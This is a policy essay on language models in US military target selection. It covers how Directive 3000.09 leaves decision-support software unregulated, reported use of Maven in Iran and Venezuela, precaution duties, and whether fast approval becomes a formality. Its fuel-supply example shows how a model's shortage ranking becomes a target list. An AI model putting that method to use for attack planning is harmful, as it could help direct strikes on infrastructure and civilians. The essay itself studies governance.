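A model's analysis of a fuel supply can be used in a plan to protect depots or to bomb them, and the person who asked for it may not know which. The main US rule on AI in weapons barely covers this work because it regulates weapons but not the software that helps people pick targets. US officials have confirmed that such software helped their forces strike about 2,000 targets in four days in Iran, but they have revealed little about what the language model inside it did.

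### From a fuel report to an attack

Suppose a ministry wants to find the weak points in its own fuel supply. A model reads delivery records, repair reports and contracts, then estimates for each site how much fuel the forces would lose if it stopped working. This shortage is the daily loss that other routes could not replace, multiplied by the number of days repairs would take.

| Site | Daily loss, in liters | Days to repair | Total shortage, in liters |
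|---|---|---|---|
| Pump station | 500,000 | 21 | 10.5 million |
| North depot | 100,000 | 60 | 6 million |
| Port terminal | 150,000 | 30 | 4.5 million |
| Rail bridge | 300,000 | 10 | 3 million |

The ministry would probably buy a spare pump first. If the records described an enemy's fuel supply, the model would do the same reading and arithmetic, but the resulting table would be a target list with the pump station at the top.

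The order of the targets depends on what the attacker wants. A commander who needs the shortage to last only ten days would put the rail bridge second, because attacking it would deprive the enemy of 3 million liters in that time, compared with only 1 million for the north depot. Someone has to tell the model the commander's goal, so prompts about the enemy's fuel tend to become more specific as an attack gets closer.

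Militaries divide the path to an attack in different ways, but a planned strike usually includes the seven steps below.

| Step | In the fuel example | What a language model can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Staff learn that the pump station exists | Search intercepts, repair notices and foreign news for mentions of it |
| Identify | Analysts establish where it is and who uses it | Compare reports and list contradictions |
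| Rank | Staff compare it with other sites | Estimate the shortage and explain the order |
| Match to a weapon | Specialists choose a weapon that would wreck the pumps and little else | Look up manuals and draft options, while other software calculates the damage |
| Approve | A commander, often with a lawyer's advice, accepts or rejects the attack | Write the summary that the commander reads |
| Strike | A missile hits the station | Very little |
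| Assess | Analysts judge whether the pumps still work | Summarize intercepted complaints about shortages |

Language models are most useful in the steps that involve a lot of reading, and most of those come before approval. Mistakes in these steps have very different consequences. If the model ranks the sites badly, the military may waste a missile on a depot that matters little. If it relies on an old report and misses that the station now powers a hospital, patients may die. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a US military manual's warning of strategic harm from "failure to exercise due diligence in target development".

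### Four ways to draw the line

A ministry that wants stricter checks on combat use needs a way to recognize it. Four plausible rules each fail on some version of the fuel example.

The simplest rule, classifying work by the tool used, would put some work in the wrong category. It would treat all work on Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's platform for intelligence and targeting, as combat use, and all work on GenAI.mil as office work. But a planner could upload public shipping statistics and news reports about enemy refineries to GenAI.mil, ask for a ranking and copy it into a strike plan. The rule would also count supply work as combat use if it were done on Maven. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes using tools like Maven to resupply artillery units with ammunition. It found that the main obstacle was data rather than software, with much of the data held in individual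 units' slides and spreadsheets.

A rule based on the user's office does not account for how much offices rely on each other's expertise. A fuel officer knows better than almost anyone how to cripple a fuel supply, so a targeting team might send the officer a map of the enemy's pipelines and ask which part would be hardest to replace. The officer works in logistics and uses a logistics model, but in answering is helping to pick a target. The targeting team also does routine administrative work, such as filing travel claims.

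A rule that applies strict checks only to work done shortly before a strike can miss the work that selected the target. The rule seems promising because staff have less time to correct a late mistake. But suppose staff rank a pump station as a target in March and a war begins in September. The first missiles hit the station because of that six-month-old analysis. Ten minutes before the strike, a press officer uses a model to draft the announcement. The rule would apply strict checks to the announcement but not to the ranking.

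Many officers prefer to ask whether a person decides. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. This distinction separates a targeting aid from an autonomous weapon well, but it doesn't separate office work from combat. Suppose a commander spends twenty minutes on the pump station and asks good questions, but the model's summary leaves out the report about the hospital. The commander makes a real decision, and the omission still contributes to the deaths. Under Deptula's distinction, the summary would count as support, as would everything else a model does short of firing.

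A better test is whether a different answer from the model could have changed who or what the military hit. By that test, the planner's ranking, the fuel officer's answer, the March analysis and the commander's summary count as part of combat, while the travel claims and the press announcement do not. But the person using the model often cannot know whether its answer could have that effect. A ministry could deal with this by checking model output when it enters a target file. Whoever added the output would have to label it, and an analyst would then have to compare it with the original reports, whichever office or tool it came from.

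### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and other "systems that are not weapon systems".

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator once activated, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some defensive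 systems, such as operator-supervised ones that protect crewed ships from incoming missiles. Both kinds of weapon need realistic testing and controls that a trained operator can readily understand.

Under the directive, a missile that flies to the pump station's coordinates is at most semi-autonomous, because an officer selected the target. This holds whether the officer spent a week studying maps or took the first target on a model's list. The directive requires the missile to pass tests in realistic conditions, but it doesn't require any test of the software that suggested the target.

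In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the Oxford policy researcher Brianna Rosen makes the same point more generally about decision support and target generation, which contribute to attacks but fall below the threshold of lethal autonomy.

The boundary is less clear when software acts on a list it produced. If the staff connected the fuel ranking directly to armed drones and removed the officer, the software and drones together would select and engage targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should define such software as an autonomous weapon. This would close a gap, but Maven would still fall outside the definition as long as a person approved each target. CSIS also suggests a much broader definition that covers any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That could include an agent that orders ammunition, which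 would bring back the problem of separating supply work from combat.

Officials and experts disagree even about what the directive requires for weapons. A defense official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop". Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no such requirement exists. The directive's text supports Horowitz, because it sets out how to get approval for weapons that need no further input from an operator. The official may have been describing the military's practice, which it could change without violating the directive.

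The directive repeats the AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, including one that its AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergo testing within those uses. This principle fits general-purpose models badly, because a model that both writes performance reviews and ranks enemy depots has no single defined use. The Pentagon could still follow it by defining and testing each use separately.

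### Revisions in 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it may have finished one without releasing it.

The update is supposed to ensure the adoption of "AI systems that respect the chain of command", a phrase broad enough to cover decision support. The same memorandum ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems by September 3 and standard methods for testing national security AI by early October. Either could set rules for a platform like Maven, but the memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the rules may not be public.

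Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the Pentagon's plan to revise its autonomous weapons policy. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked how the Pentagon would protect Americans and allies from unintended harm after revising the policy in such a "compressed" time, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The US military may have changed its targeting doctrine too. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's blog post, summarizes a Bloomberg report from June about doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but has not released. According to the post, commanders would supervise AI target recommendations and could veto them, instead of approving each attack in advance. This is weak evidence because it is a secondhand account of an unpublished document. If it is accurate, the change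 matters most when commanders are busy, because a target that nobody has looked at would be attacked instead of staying off the strike list.

Congress has come closer to regulating decision support directly. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would require guidelines for AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The bill lists operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets).

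This wording would cover a tool the Pentagon bought to rank enemy depots. It might not cover GenAI.mil, even if a planner uses it to rank the same depots, because the Pentagon can say it intends the site for office work. Removing "intended to" would close that gap, but the guidelines would then have to define which everyday prompts are exempt.

### The duty to take precautions

The law of war covers some of the work that the directive leaves out. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

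Because the duty covers planners, it applies to an officer who uses a model to choose the pump station as well as to the commander who approves the strike. Reading the model's summary would probably not be enough if the officer had time to open the reports behind it. A faster model can raise the standard. If it can search 500 local news articles in a minute for mentions of the hospital, that search becomes feasible, and skipping it is harder to excuse.

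How much checking is feasible also depends on how urgent the attack is. A crew under fire may have seconds, but a pump station does not move, so staff who allow only two minutes to check such a target have usually chosen that limit themselves. The law still leaves a large gap, because it applies to what people did and does not require any particular test of the software they used.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those with unpredictable effects. Its position on decision-support tools is softer. It accepts that they can help people make better decisions, but insists that they support human judgment rather than replace it. This is hard to apply in cases like the fuel summary, because a model can influence a judgment that a person still makes.

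Other governments have chosen similarly flexible words. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists "appropriate human oversight" in British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. In September 2025, 42 states supported "meaningful human control" in talks on autonomous weapons. None of these phrases sets a minimum review time or specifies what a person must read before approving an attack. The United States deliberately keeps its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", vague because it argues that the right level varies with the situation.

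### Reported use in Venezuela and Iran

Maven Smart System is a platform that combines data from many sources on a digital map, and a language model is one of its components. Evidence that the military used Maven in a strike therefore does not show that a language model found or ranked the target.

The platform is now central to US operations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every regional command already used it when a March 2026 memorandum from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, which gives it stable funding.

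The next table grades the main claims about its use and about the models inside it.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| US forces used Maven in the war with Iran | Officially confirmed |
| With Maven, they sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Court record, from a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief |
| A government version of Grok operates within Maven | Court record, from the same declaration |
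| Claude was part of Maven during the early strikes on Iran | Press reports, largely from unnamed sources |
| The military used Claude in an operation that an Anthropic executive asked about | Court record |
| That operation was the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 | Press reports, largely from unnamed sources |
| People made the final decisions on strikes in Iran | Official statement, without published evidence |

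#### Venezuela

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not name the operation the Anthropic executive asked about, so the link to Venezuela rests on press reports. Even if those reports are right, Claude could have done anything from translating a document to helping plan the raid. Neither the court's account nor Under Secretary Michael's complaint about the executive's question shows what it did.

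#### Iran

The evidence on Iran is stronger. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made the claim about 2,000 targets in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed was authentic. Stanley (2026) also discussed Maven in connection with Operation Epic Fury, the US name for the campaign, in written testimony to a House subcommittee in May.

Grok's role is less certain. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, Stanley praised "the greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model". But the sentence about 2,000 targets credits Maven, and neither sentence places Grok inside Maven during those 96 hours. Press reports from early March describe Claude as the model inside Maven at the time, and eWeek writes that Maven ran on Claude before the government changed suppliers. The quoted testimony therefore does not fully support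 the headline. The filing did not describe Grok as making decisions itself.

Stanley's numbers show how many targets US forces attacked, but not how many of those were what the military thought they were.

### How much time and information people have

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said on March 11 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", then added that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds, according to CSET. Cooper's remarks cover who approves a strike, but not how long they review it or how much of what they see comes from a model.

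The pace of the strikes gives only a rough idea of how long officers spent on each target. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Ten officers working in parallel around the clock would have had more than 14 minutes per target. The staff had probably also approved many fixed targets before the war started, perhaps after weeks of study.

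According to CSET, the XVIII Airborne Corps showed that 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that needed 2,000 people in 2003. Much of the saving may come from work that needed little judgment, such as copying coordinates from one system to another. But the smaller team also has far fewer people who might notice that a targeted building has become a hospital.

The best-known account of how long approval takes comes from Israel and does not involve a language model. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported on Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. An unnamed intelligence officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target at the approval stage, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts. The account shows how little a required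 approval can involve, but it is weak evidence about American practice.

The Cove's article discusses how to judge a commander when the whole process takes less than 90 seconds, a figure it assumes for the sake of argument. The Pentagon could provide measured times, since software like Maven can log when an officer opens a target file, which reports they read and when they approve the strike.

### Better analysis or a formality

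People who favor these tools argue that slow analysis also causes mistakes. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the military had often left information unused because it had too few analysts. In the fuel example, the report about the hospital could be among those nobody has read. A model that processes them all gives the commander a better chance of learning about the hospital, as long as its summary includes that report.

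Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran, although AI changed how people exercised it.

Critics doubt that approval works as a safeguard at this speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It criticizes systems in which a person only monitors the machine and can step in, so its argument applies less directly to a commander who has to approve each target. But a commander who has to approve hundreds of targets may behave much like someone who only monitors the machine.

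Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a traditional planning group brings together people with different expertise, who check one another's work. An AI system may consider the same factors, he argued, but staff can hardly reconstruct how it reached its answer. If a fuel specialist ranks the pump station first, a lawyer can ask why. A model will also give reasons when asked, but they may not be the ones that produced the ranking.

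Both sides could be right, because a process with a lower error rate can still lead to more wrong strikes if it proposes more targets. The figures in the next table are hypothetical. A slow process proposes 100 targets, 4% of them wrong, and a fast one proposes 1,000, 2% of them wrong. Careful officers reject three-quarters of the wrong targets, and officers who treat approval as a formality reject one-quarter.

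| Process | Wrong targets proposed | Wrong targets hit | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow analysis, careful approval | 4 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Fast analysis, careful approval | 20 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Fast analysis, approval as a formality | 20 | 15 | 1.5% |

With careful approval, the faster process halves the error rate, but the number of wrong strikes rises from one to five. If approval becomes a formality, the error rate is higher than before, despite the better analysis.

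The result depends on how a military uses the time it saves. If it struck the same 100 targets and spent the extra hours checking them, it would make fewer mistakes by either measure. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which suggests the United States used at least some of the time to strike more targets. That could be justified if it shortened the war, but the number of strikes alone cannot show that it did.

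The share of proposed targets that officers reject would be useful evidence. A rate near zero could mean that the lists were excellent or that nobody was checking them. Damage assessments could help distinguish the two. For each wrong target the military hit, investigators could check whether a report available at the time would have revealed the mistake and whether the officer who approved the strike had opened it.
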